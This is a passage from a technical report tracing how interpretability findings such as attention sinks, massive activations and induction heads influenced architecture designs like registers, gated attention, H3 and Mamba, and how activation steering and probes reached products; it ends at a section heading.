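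*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) gives the same account and traces the values to a few early feed-forward blocks, which greatly amplify any token whose vector points in a particular direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single input to such a block controls whether the values appear. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), massive activations in Google's Gemma 3 can exceed about 65,500, the largest number that a common 16-bit format can represent, and turn into infinities.

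If models use massive activations to create biases that attention lacks, building such a bias into attention should make massive activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues gave each attention head of a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value that belong to no token. This model developed no massive activations, while an ordinary GPT-2 and one with a dedicated sink token both did. All three predicted text equally well, so developers had no reason from this experiment to expect the change to produce a better model.

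An attention sink may let a head add a constant to its output, or may just give the head somewhere to put its attention. Gu and colleagues tested the first possibility by adding a learned constant directly to each head's output, and the share of heads with a sink fell only from 18.2 to 17.5 percent. Adding an extra key with a value of zero, which contributes nothing to the output, did remove the sink from the first token. In small models, at least, having somewhere to put attention seems to matter more than adding a constant.

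### Register tokens in vision models

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Five months before Sun and colleagues' paper, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported large values in these models in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They had been investigating why Meta's image model DINOv2, which was good at tasks such as estimating depth, did badly with LOST, a method that uses a model's internal features to locate objects without labels.

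DINOv2's attention maps had bright specks in areas of plain background. The tokens there were outliers, with vectors about ten times longer than normal, and they made up 2.37 percent of all tokens in the largest model. Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to see what information they held. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 41.7 percent of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8 percent of the time from an outlier. They identified the type of aircraft in a photo 17.1 percent of the time from an ordinary token and 79.1 percent of the time from an outlier. The researchers inferred that the model overwrites redundant patches and uses them to store information about the whole image.

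To remove the outlier patches, Darcet and colleagues added four learned tokens, called registers, which correspond to no patch and which the model discards at the end. This takes less than 2 percent more computation. Models trained with registers had no outlier patches. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3 to 84.8 percent, and its score for labelling every pixel of an image rose from 46.6 to 47.9. On one set of photos, LOST's success rate rose from 35.3 to 55.4 percent with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 percent with DeiT-III, another vision model, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1 percent. Darcet and colleagues trained each model both with and without registers, so these results are good evidence of a benefit, although its size depends on the model and the task.

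Sun and colleagues later explained registers differently. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, they found massive activations in only one of the four. When they replaced the contents of all four in every layer with averages over 10,000 images, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0 percent. Darcet and colleagues had identified the aircraft type from a register 71.1 percent of the time, so registers hold information about the image, but classification apparently doesn't depend on it. Sun and colleagues did not repeat the test on labelling pixels or locating objects, where registers help more.

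*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) fits the bias explanation. A single untrained token reproduced most of the effect of four trained registers, which suggests that registers mainly hold large activations. The method can also add registers to already trained models without retraining them.

Meta has released DINOv2 both with and without registers, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses both versions to reassess the original findings. *ViT-5* (2026) describes a family of vision transformers that each have four registers. Their attention maps are clearer than an older model's, but the paper attributes this to the combination of registers and a new way of encoding position, so it is stronger evidence that registers are being adopted than that they help.

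### An extra term in the softmax

Language models can get a similar escape route from a change to one formula. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post from July 2023, proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

Because exp(0) is 1, this has the same effect as adding an imaginary token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the 1 with exp(z), where z is a number learned separately for each head, and DeepSeek-V4 later did the same. The following table shows the total attention on three real tokens under each formula, with z = 3 as an example.

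| Scores of the three tokens | Ordinary softmax | Miller's formula | Learned term, z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.968 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0.803 | 0.169 |
| −4, −5, −6 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.001 |

The ratios between the tokens' attention weights are the same in all nine cases. Miller's formula mainly affects heads whose scores are all low, while a head with a high z adds little unless a token matches strongly. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) discusses the limitation that a head cannot adjust z to suit a particular text, because z does not depend on the input.

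Miller had been reading about quantization and wanted to remove the outliers that make it difficult. The post contains no experiments, but Miller was "99.44% sure" that the change would work and invited others to test it.

OpenAI reports no test of its version, which lacks the learned value vector that Sun and colleagues included. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests the missing vector as a possible reason that massive activations persist at the first token of gpt-oss, since without it a head can avoid adding anything but cannot add a constant.

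Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) contains the missing comparison. MiMo-V2-Flash is an open 309-billion-parameter model that uses the same term as gpt-oss. In 39 of its 48 layers, each token can attend only to the last 128 tokens, which makes the KV cache nearly six times smaller for long texts. Xiaomi first tried this design on a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Test model | MMLU (knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K (easier maths) | MATH (harder maths) |
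|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, no extra term | 54.9 | 52.4 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, extra term | 58.3 | 56.1 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

Short windows, which shrink the cache, lowered knowledge and reasoning scores by more than 2 points when used alone, and adding the extra term more than made up for the loss. The evidence is limited because Xiaomi reports only one score per version and trained these models on 250 billion tokens, compared with 27 trillion for the released model. It also did not report results for a full-attention model with the extra term, which might have improved too.

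In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, however, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found no consistent improvement in perplexity when they added the gpt-oss term to a 10-billion-parameter model. Some heads moved their surplus attention to the new term, while others continued to use the first token. The researchers left the term out of the final design, which the Chinese company MiniMax uses in its open model MiniMax-M3.

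The two results are probably compatible. MiniMax's layers can select the first tokens of a text from any distance, but Xiaomi's short-window layers cannot reach them after 128 tokens. The term may therefore be most useful in heads that cannot reach a natural sink, such as those in the short-window layers of gpt-oss.

### Gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, leave the softmax alone and change what happens after it. Once a head has computed its weighted sum of value vectors, they multiply the result by a gate:

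gated output = output ⊙ σ(xW)

Here x is the current token's normalized hidden state, W is a learned matrix, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If an entry of xW is −4, the gate reduces the corresponding entry of the output to 1.8 percent of its value. A head can therefore add almost nothing even though its attention weights sum to one. The gate depends on the token, unlike the z in gpt-oss.

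The team, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen, compared more than 30 variants. These results are for a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Variant | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
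| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Separate gates that stay above 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Separate gates also raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8. They add 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, so the larger parameter count does not explain the improvement. A much smaller version, with one gate value per head and 1.6 million extra parameters, reached a perplexity of 5.792. The gates slow the model down by less than 2 percent.

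Gating the value vectors shrank the largest activations by 88 percent, but the first token still received nearly 30 percent of attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that an attention sink can exist without massive activations. Sun and colleagues' account may still describe how sinks usually form, but sinks must also be able to form in another way.

Removing the sink can account for only part of the benefit, because gates that stay above 0.5 barely reduce the sink yet produced nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to non-linearity. The matrix that produces a head's values and the one that processes its output are consecutive linear steps, equivalent to a single step, and almost any non-linear operation between them lets the model compute more. Normalizing each head's output there, without a gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847.

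The gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, training without gates failed at a learning rate of 0.008. The gated model trained normally at that rate and reached a perplexity of 7.078, compared with 7.363 for the ungated model at a lower rate. The gated model reached 7.101 at the lower rate, so most of the improvement did not depend on the higher rate. In a 28-layer model, the gates reduced perplexity by 0.095 after 400 billion tokens but only 0.050 after 3.5 trillion, so the gain may shrink with longer training.

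The largest effect was on texts longer than those in training. At 32,000 tokens, the longest training length, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a test of long-text abilities, and the ungated model scored 79.5. Qiu and colleagues then extended both models to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which rescales how a model represents position. The gated model's score fell to 58.8 and the ungated model's to 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt badly to the rescaling, but have no theory to support this. Rizwan and colleagues caution that developers now deploy different architectures and much longer contexts than those tested.

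*LT2* (2026) provides some confirmation from another kind of model, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. In the 1.3-billion-parameter versions, the gate slightly improved every variant that used softmax attention.

Qwen's developers adopted the gate quickly. The conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that the Qwen3-Next models use it. Sebastian Raschka's online explainer *gated attention* describes the 80-billion-parameter version as 48 layers in a repeating pattern of three layers with a fixed-size memory followed by one with gated attention. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post written with the Qwen team, reports that the pattern continued from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8.

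*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that the gate matters more in a hybrid model, because only a quarter of its layers can search the whole text and they should not waste their attention on the first token. This is plausible, but published comparisons of the hybrid design do not test it. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that the hybrid beats a full-attention model on 8 of 9 benchmarks, but warns that the result does not show which component helped.

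It is unclear whether future Qwen models will keep the gate. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an August 2026 preview of Qwen4, has sparse attention in the layers that used to have gated attention. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF*, which reproduces Qwen's model card, calls this a reworking of the earlier pairing, which could mean that the gate was either kept or dropped.

### How much the designs owe to the finding

Earlier observations of large values inspired registers and Miller's formula, which both came out in 2023, before the 2024 paper on massive activations. Miller relied on *Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 paper by Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm, which traced outliers to attention heads learning to do nothing. It proposed two remedies, a modified softmax and a gate. Miller thought the gate needed too many new parameters and looked for something simpler. OpenAI then cited Miller and used a learned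 version of the same formula in a released model, so the path from observation to model is fairly clear. But the Qualcomm team and Miller both wanted to make models easier to compress, so they intended the efficiency gain.

Registers are the strongest example of a change that came from looking inside a model. Darcet and colleagues found the strange tokens, used probes to form a theory about them, and designed a fix based on that theory. The fix worked, though the theory may be partly wrong. They acknowledge that the Memory Transformer had already improved a translation model by adding similar tokens in 2020, but their analysis gave people a reason to use such tokens in vision. Better performance was again a goal, along with cleaner attention maps, which also make these models easier to interpret.

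Gated attention came more from trial and error. Neural networks had used gates since the 1990s, and the Forgetting Transformer had already applied one to the output of softmax attention with good results. Qiu and colleagues became interested in gates partly because of a method that routes tokens to different attention experts. When they reduced it to a single expert, so that there was nothing to route, most of the improvement remained, and they suspected that the gate was responsible. They then compared many positions for the gate and used measurements of sinks and massive activations to help explain why the best one worked. Research on outliers had produced a similar gate two years earlier, in the Qualcomm paper, which they call the closest earlier work. It is unclear whether that paper influenced their choice, but a team testing 30 variants would probably have found the best position anyway.

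A newer Qwen component is more directly linked to research on extreme values. LMSYS reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses GatedNorm-style gating when its layers read from the residual stream. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), which proposed GatedNorm, argues that models use extreme values to rescale their hidden states, since one huge entry shrinks all the others at the next normalization. GatedNorm adds a gate so that the model can rescale them directly. In models that already had gated attention, this lowered both the loss and the size of the outliers. A coarser gate, with one number for the whole vector, reduced the outliers about as much but left performance close to the baseline, so reducing outliers was not enough to improve the model.

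## Induction heads and new sequence architectures: the authors' own accounts

The attention changes in gpt-oss and the Qwen models repair an existing part of the transformer. Other researchers have used an interpretability finding, the induction head, to help replace most or all of attention with something that needs less compute. Between December 2022 and December 2023, researchers designing several new architectures wrote that they had drawn on this finding. One of those architectures, H3, alarmed some AI safety researchers and helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal on publishing.

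### The two-head circuit

After a model has read the tokens "red kite and red", "kite" is a good guess for the next token because it followed "red" last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers produce this guess.

The first is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the current hidden state.

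| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Does the copy match "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing | No |
| 2 | kite | red | Yes |
| 3 | and | kite | No |
| 4 | red | and | No |

The second, in a later layer, is the induction head. Its query at position 4 represents the current token, "red", and its keys represent the copied tokens. Only position 2 matches, so the head attends there and copies the token at that position, "kite", which makes "kite" more likely as the next token.

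One ordinary layer isn't enough, because an attention score depends only on the two hidden states that the head compares. Until an earlier head copies "red" into position 2, the hidden state there has no information about the token before "kite". A head that matched tokens directly would attend to position 1 and copy "red".

The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised.

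### How much induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads cause in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In the models they followed through training, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th (e^0.4). Induction heads formed during the same period. Single-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

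Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so the researchers also intervened. They changed the attention formula to blend each key with the key before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

where each head learns its own α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. A head can now match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In another experiment, the researchers removed individual heads from small trained models. In models without feed-forward blocks, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

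The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and they describe the overall case as circumstantial. Even in small models with feed-forward blocks, they think the effect of removing heads only suggests that induction heads are the main mechanism. They also note that a large model might switch to another mechanism later in training while its score stays the same. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found induction heads that also translated between English, French and German. This makes it plausible that the same heads do more than literal copying, but the examples were few and selected.

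Designers of new architectures have reason to care about copying even if induction heads are not the only cause of in-context learning. If language models often predict the next token by copying from earlier in the text, a model that copies badly will predict badly.

### State space models

A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token. A state space model compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, which it updates at each token:

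xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at token i, xᵢ is the state, yᵢ is the output, and A, B and C are learned matrices. The full version also passes some of the input straight to the output. To generate the next token, the model needs only its latest state, so neither memory use nor time per token grows as the text gets longer.

State space models also need less computation to train on long texts. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, N. When A, B and C are the same at every step, an engineer can combine all the updates into one convolution, whose computation grows with N log N. For 100,000 tokens, N² is 10 billion and N log₂ N is about 1.7 million. The difference in practice is much smaller. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) reports that state space models were still slower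 than transformers at the time because they used the hardware poorly.

With fixed matrices, however, what the model keeps cannot depend on the content of the text. If the state is a single number and A is 0.9, for example, an input's contribution shrinks to 35 percent after ten tokens, whether it was a name or an "um".

### H3 and its two tests

Fu and colleagues investigated why state space models were worse than transformers at language. They trained two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a special token appears in a 30-token sequence and again at the end, and the model has to recall the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and has to answer "2".

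| Model | Accuracy on the induction head task | Accuracy on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space designs. From their failures, Fu and colleagues inferred that such models could not reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens at different positions. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both:

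output = Q ⊙ M(S(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V resemble the queries, keys and values of attention, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. S and M are state space models. S holds the last few inputs and shifts them by one place at each step, while M can hold information for the rest of the text. When H3 processes "red kite and red", S supplies the key for "red" just as the value for "kite" arrives, and their product puts "kite" into M under the label "red". When "red" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves what M has stored under that label.

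S therefore does the job of the previous-token head. Fu and colleagues come close to saying this in their appendix, where they sketch how two attention layers could solve associative recall, "inspired by the construction of" Olsson and colleagues, and note that the first layer approximates a shift matrix like the one in S. This correspondence between one part of the new layer and one part of the circuit is much stronger evidence of influence than a citation in an introduction. But the multiplications and the overall layout came from linear attention, an older approximation of attention that also has a fixed-size memory.

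To see whether the tests mattered for real text, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on web pages. They also trained hybrids, in which two layers kept ordinary attention. These are the perplexities:

| Main layer | No attention | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | Not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

The H3 hybrid had a lower perplexity than the 20.6 of an ordinary transformer, the architecture it was meant to replace. At 1.3 billion parameters, a hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a transformer.

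H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces was 3.0 points without attention but only 0.2 points in hybrids that included attention. An induction circuit needs only two attention layers, so the hybrids could probably copy from earlier text even if their other layers could not. The parts of H3 inspired by induction heads therefore seem to have mattered a lot in a model without attention but very little in a hybrid.

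### Passing the test was not enough

Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3 to any number of alternating convolutions and multiplications. They write that they used tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to identify which properties of attention a replacement should have, such as mixing tokens in a way that depends on the text. They also made the recall tests harder, for example by enlarging the vocabulary, and used them to compare designs before training expensive language models. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less computation and no attention. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the Hyena operation ran 100 times faster than attention.

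Designs such as H3 and Hyena still predicted text less well than attention. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and sorted their errors by type. One type involved tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same text, such as a surname after a first name, excluding pairs common enough to memorise in training. These tokens made up 6.4 percent of the total but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap between attention and the other designs. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

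H3 and Hyena had both done well on associative recall, so the test must have been too easy. Each text contained only one question, always at the same position, and the vocabulary was small. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances. Arora and colleagues wrote a new test with several questions per text and found that Hyena and similar designs need wider hidden states as the text gets longer, while attention does not. Adding sparse attention that depends on the text closed 97.4 percent of the gap with attention. They describe their work as inspired by mechanistic interpretability, but the measurement that exposed the problem required only the models' predictions.

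Some of the gap is unavoidable. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) proved that any recurrent model can pass the new test in general only if its state grows in proportion to the length of the text. This is because a memory of fixed size cannot hold an unlimited number of arbitrary pairs. Their design, Based, combines linear attention over the whole text with ordinary attention over about the last 64 tokens. They compared it with a strong transformer and with Mamba, a state space model from December 2023. All three models had about 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

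| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy extracting facts from documents (FDA test) | Tokens generated per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 73.2% | 0.99 |
| Based | 7.43 | 24.4% | 24.28 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 12.9% | 25.69 |

The three models have nearly the same perplexity, but the transformer is far better at finding facts in a document. This is a good reason to keep some attention layers in a model that has to answer questions about long texts.

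### Mamba and the claim of direct influence

Orgad and colleagues use Mamba as their example of interpretability shaping future models. They argue that induction heads provided a mechanism for in-context learning that earlier state space models lacked, and that this directly influenced Mamba's selective state updates. The Mamba paper supports only part of this claim.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let B, C and the step size of the update depend on the current token. In the simplest case, the update becomes

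gₜ = σ(linear function of xₜ)

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

where xₜ is now the input and hₜ the state. If the model sets gₜ to 0 for a filler word, the state passes through unchanged. If it sets gₜ to 1 for an important name, the name replaces what was there. A model with fixed matrices is like one with the same g for every token, which is why it forgets names and fillers at the same rate.

Gu and Dao write that they built on "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". So induction heads were one of two stated motivations. The other task, selective copying, asks a model to reproduce certain tokens while ignoring irrelevant ones scattered between them. It is a variant of a much older copying test, and Gu and Dao note that other researchers had introduced it in 2019 under another name. They used it for their clearest comparison of models with and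 without selective updates:

| Surrounding design | Fixed updates | Selective updates |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 18.3% | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 99.8% |

On the induction task, they trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Mamba still scored perfectly on sequences of more than a million tokens, while no other model worked beyond twice the training length. This is impressive, but the task requires remembering only one association. Mamba scored 12.9 percent on the document test, which involves many associations, so success with one guarantees little about success with many.

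Gu and Dao credit the idea for the updates themselves to the gates of recurrent neural networks, an older family of models that also read text one token at a time. They prove that the simple case above is exactly such a gate, and say that this connection determined how they made the step size depend on the input. They also report that people had already tried special cases of selection in state space models. The obstacle had been speed, because updates that vary from token to token rule out the convolution that made training fast. Gu and Dao solved this with an algorithm, not drawn from interpretability research, that keeps the large intermediate states in the chip's fastest memory.

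Induction heads therefore influenced Mamba, though it would be too strong to say they did so directly. They helped Gu and Dao explain what earlier models lacked and gave them a way to test for it. The fix came from recurrent networks, and making it practical required solving a hardware problem.

### What the acknowledgements can prove

Poli and colleagues write in Hyena's acknowledgements that the work "would not have been possible without" earlier research that included Olsson's. Taken literally, this is the counterfactual claim that matters most for decisions about secrecy. But people often write such things to be gracious, and few have seriously considered what they would have done without the earlier work. Authors also have some incentive to connect their work to a popular topic, and they can forget influences that mattered more. An acknowledgement is therefore good evidence that the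 authors knew a finding and thought it useful, but weak evidence that they needed it.

Several acknowledgements are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from overlapping groups of researchers. Tri Dao co-wrote the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers. Christopher Ré co-wrote the H3, Hyena, Based and *Zoology* papers, and Fu and colleagues thank Albert Gu for discussing H3's architecture. These five papers look more like one circle of researchers taking up and developing an idea than five independent cases of influence.

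Associative recall is much older than the induction head. Arora and colleagues trace the task back to work from 1969 and to Hopfield networks, which John Hopfield designed in 1982 to retrieve stored patterns. In 2014 and 2016, researchers tested recurrent networks on almost the same task as H3's, and Fu and colleagues cite the 2016 paper as their source for it. By 2020, researchers were also using artificial tasks to check new transformer designs. The designers of H3 would almost certainly have had the recall test available even if nobody had found an induction head.

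Most artificial tasks have little to do with language, but Olsson and colleagues added a reason to take such a test seriously. They found evidence that transformers acquire this skill early in training and that much of their in-context learning may depend on it, which made it a sensible place to look for the weakness of state space models. The induction version also showed that weakness more clearly. Gated State Spaces scored 78 percent on associative recall but 6.8 percent on the induction task, barely better than guessing.

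Olsson's finding probably brought H3 forward by about a year at most, and Mamba by less, though this is a rough guess that can't be verified. The paper appeared in March 2022 and H3 in December, and a team comparing errors on real text could have found the same weakness without Olsson's paper.

The tests have remained in use more than H3 itself. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) uses six tasks, including selective copying and three kinds of recall, to screen designs before scaling them up. *Geometric SSM* (2025) extends the induction task so that a sequence of several tokens, rather than a single one, signals what to recall. This kind of reuse is easy to overlook because the tests are not part of the finished model.

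### The dispute over H3

In 2023, one safety researcher cited H3 as a real case of interpretability work helping someone design a more efficient model, a danger that had been mostly theoretical. The researcher doubted that H3 or Hyena would speed up AI much, and thought such an architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Still, they took H3 as evidence that understanding models better can advance capabilities as well as safety, and called this a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability work. They also considered publishing extremely valuable, and were unsure whether it was worth the risk.

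Another participant went further, arguing that far more papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities than to improve alignment. The only new alignment method this person could name was activation steering. They argued that Anthropic's researchers had studied transformers in general, and that general knowledge is more likely to help with the easier problem, which the participant took to be capabilities. The participant recommended studying models' values instead. Others objected that it was unfair to judge exploratory research by whether it had already produced alignment methods, and that it might reveal problems nobody had thought to target.

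Lawrence Chan was less worried, replying that people had credited interpretability with capability advances before but that, as far as Chan knew, none had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted with scale. Chan cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computation usually beat designs with hand-built structure. Exceptions include attention and residual connections. Chan also repeated the heavy-tails caveat from the proposal with Hobbhahn, that a single advance that did persist could matter a great deal.

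Chan was right about H3 and Hyena, which did not replace the transformer. But the wider family of architectures has done much better than either side expected, and the claim that nothing in this line of work has survived scaling relies on evidence from 2023. Most layers in Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 now have a fixed-size memory instead of full attention. In Qwen3-Next, these layers use Gated DeltaNet, which was developed from Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba.

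Even so, the new hybrids are not a large capabilities externality of interpretability. What they took from Mamba was mainly selective updates, which came from recurrent networks, and the algorithm that made those updates fast. They also keep some full attention, which in Fu and colleagues' experiment removed nearly all of H3's advantage over a layer that could not pass the induction test. That experiment used small models, and recall in the other layers might matter more in a large hybrid working with very long texts. Potts's statement that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models is still reasonable if "led to" means that the discovery helped the models' designers see what to fix.

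## Activation steering and internal probes in products and training

A critic in the H3 dispute credited interpretability with one new alignment method, activation steering. Steering clearly depends on interpretability, because an engineer has to find a concept inside a model before adding it to the model's activations, but its usefulness is less clear. Since 2023, companies have turned steering into a public demonstration and a hosted service for developers. Researchers have also begun to use similar internal signals to train models, which has started a new argument about safety.

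### Computing and adding a steering vector

Steering relies on the observation that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's hidden state. To find such a direction, researchers run the model on prompts that contain a concept and on prompts that don't, and record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The simplest steering vector, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) defines it, is the difference between the two averages:

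v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

While the model writes its answer, they add a multiple of this vector to the hidden state in the same layer:

new h = h + αv

Suppose the hidden state has only three dimensions. Two cheerful prompts give (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), which average (4, 1, 1). Two neutral prompts give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), which average (1, 2, 1). The steering vector is then (3, −1, 0), and with α = 0.5 a hidden state of (2, 2, 5) becomes (3.5, 1.5, 5). The third dimension varies from prompt to prompt but has the same average in both sets, so steering doesn't change it. The two sets should therefore differ only in the concept. If the cheerful prompts were also shorter, the vector would probably make answers shorter too.

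A good value of α depends on how long the hidden-state vectors are, which varies between layers and models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) corrects for this by scaling v to a length of 1 and multiplying it by the layer's average hidden-state length, n̄:

added vector = α · n̄ · v / ‖v‖

One study steered models from three families along 1,035 pairs of opposed features by adding a vector at every position of the response. It used strengths (α) between 0.1 and 0.5, where 0.1 means the vector is a tenth as long as a typical hidden state in the model. Other methods add a vector at a single position. Bau Lab describes one that steers code models towards correct type annotations by changing activations only at the last token of the prompt.

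Researchers who don't know which concepts to look for can train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. A language model usually labels each feature based on texts in which the feature is active. An engineer steers with a feature by fixing its strength at a chosen value. Raising the strength from 2 to 100, for example, adds 98 times the feature's direction to the hidden state.

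*IE-MAS*, a paper on image captioning, traces steering back to Subramani and colleagues, who extracted steering vectors from trained language models. In 2023, Turner and colleagues generalized this into a method they called activation addition, which they used to change the sentiment and style of a model's text. That year, Li and colleagues steered models towards truthful answers. Orgad and colleagues cite both 2023 papers as examples of interpretability giving people direct control over a model.

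### Demonstrations, tools and products

In the best-known demonstration of steering, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with a strengthened feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as a 24-hour research demo in May 2024 (*Golden Gate Claude*). The model kept bringing up the bridge or answered as if it were the bridge. Simon Willison (2024) quoted a recipe in which it told the cook to wipe away any fog and pour melted chocolate over the bridge. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, reproduced the experiment with open models at Hugging Face.

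Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, launched its Ember service on 23 December 2024 to make steering useful to developers. It called Ember the first hosted interface for mechanistic interpretability. Developers could use it to work with sparse autoencoder features in models such as Llama 3.3 70B without running the models themselves. Goodfire named the Japanese technology company Rakuten and the safety organisation Apollo Research as early users. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated its autoencoder demo and programming interface, according to a notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

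Ember is also one of the few cases in which a company restricted access to interpretability results. According to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*, the company removed features associated with harmful content before launch, filtered inputs and outputs, and let safety researchers apply to study the removed features. But these controls applied only to the service. On 10 January 2025, Goodfire announced open-source autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which people could run without the service's filters.

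Developers can also steer open models with free software. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, can load steering vectors, which its developers call control vectors. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, July 2026) presents a toolkit that collects steering methods for language models. These tools show that developers are interested in steering, but they don't show that many people use products that rely on it.

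The evidence of product use is better for probes, which read a model's activations without changing them. In October 2025, Goodfire reported deploying probes to production with Rakuten to detect personally identifiable information. The probes work on sparse autoencoder features, so this use depends directly on interpretability research. The probes protect users' privacy but don't make the model more capable.

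Orgad and colleagues suggest some reasons why few people outside the field have adopted interpretability methods. Most methods require access to a model's weights and activations, which customers of closed models don't have. The methods also require specialised software and a good understanding of a model's internals, so developers tend to choose a simpler alternative when there is one. For steering, the obvious alternative is an instruction in the prompt.

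Steering saves too little memory over prompting to matter much, so it has to produce better answers to be worth using. An instruction of 100 tokens adds about 33 MB to the KV cache of Llama-3-70B, while a steering vector for one layer takes up 16 KB. But 33 MB is less than a thousandth of the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens, and a server can store an instruction once for all users who share it.

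### Steering compared with prompting

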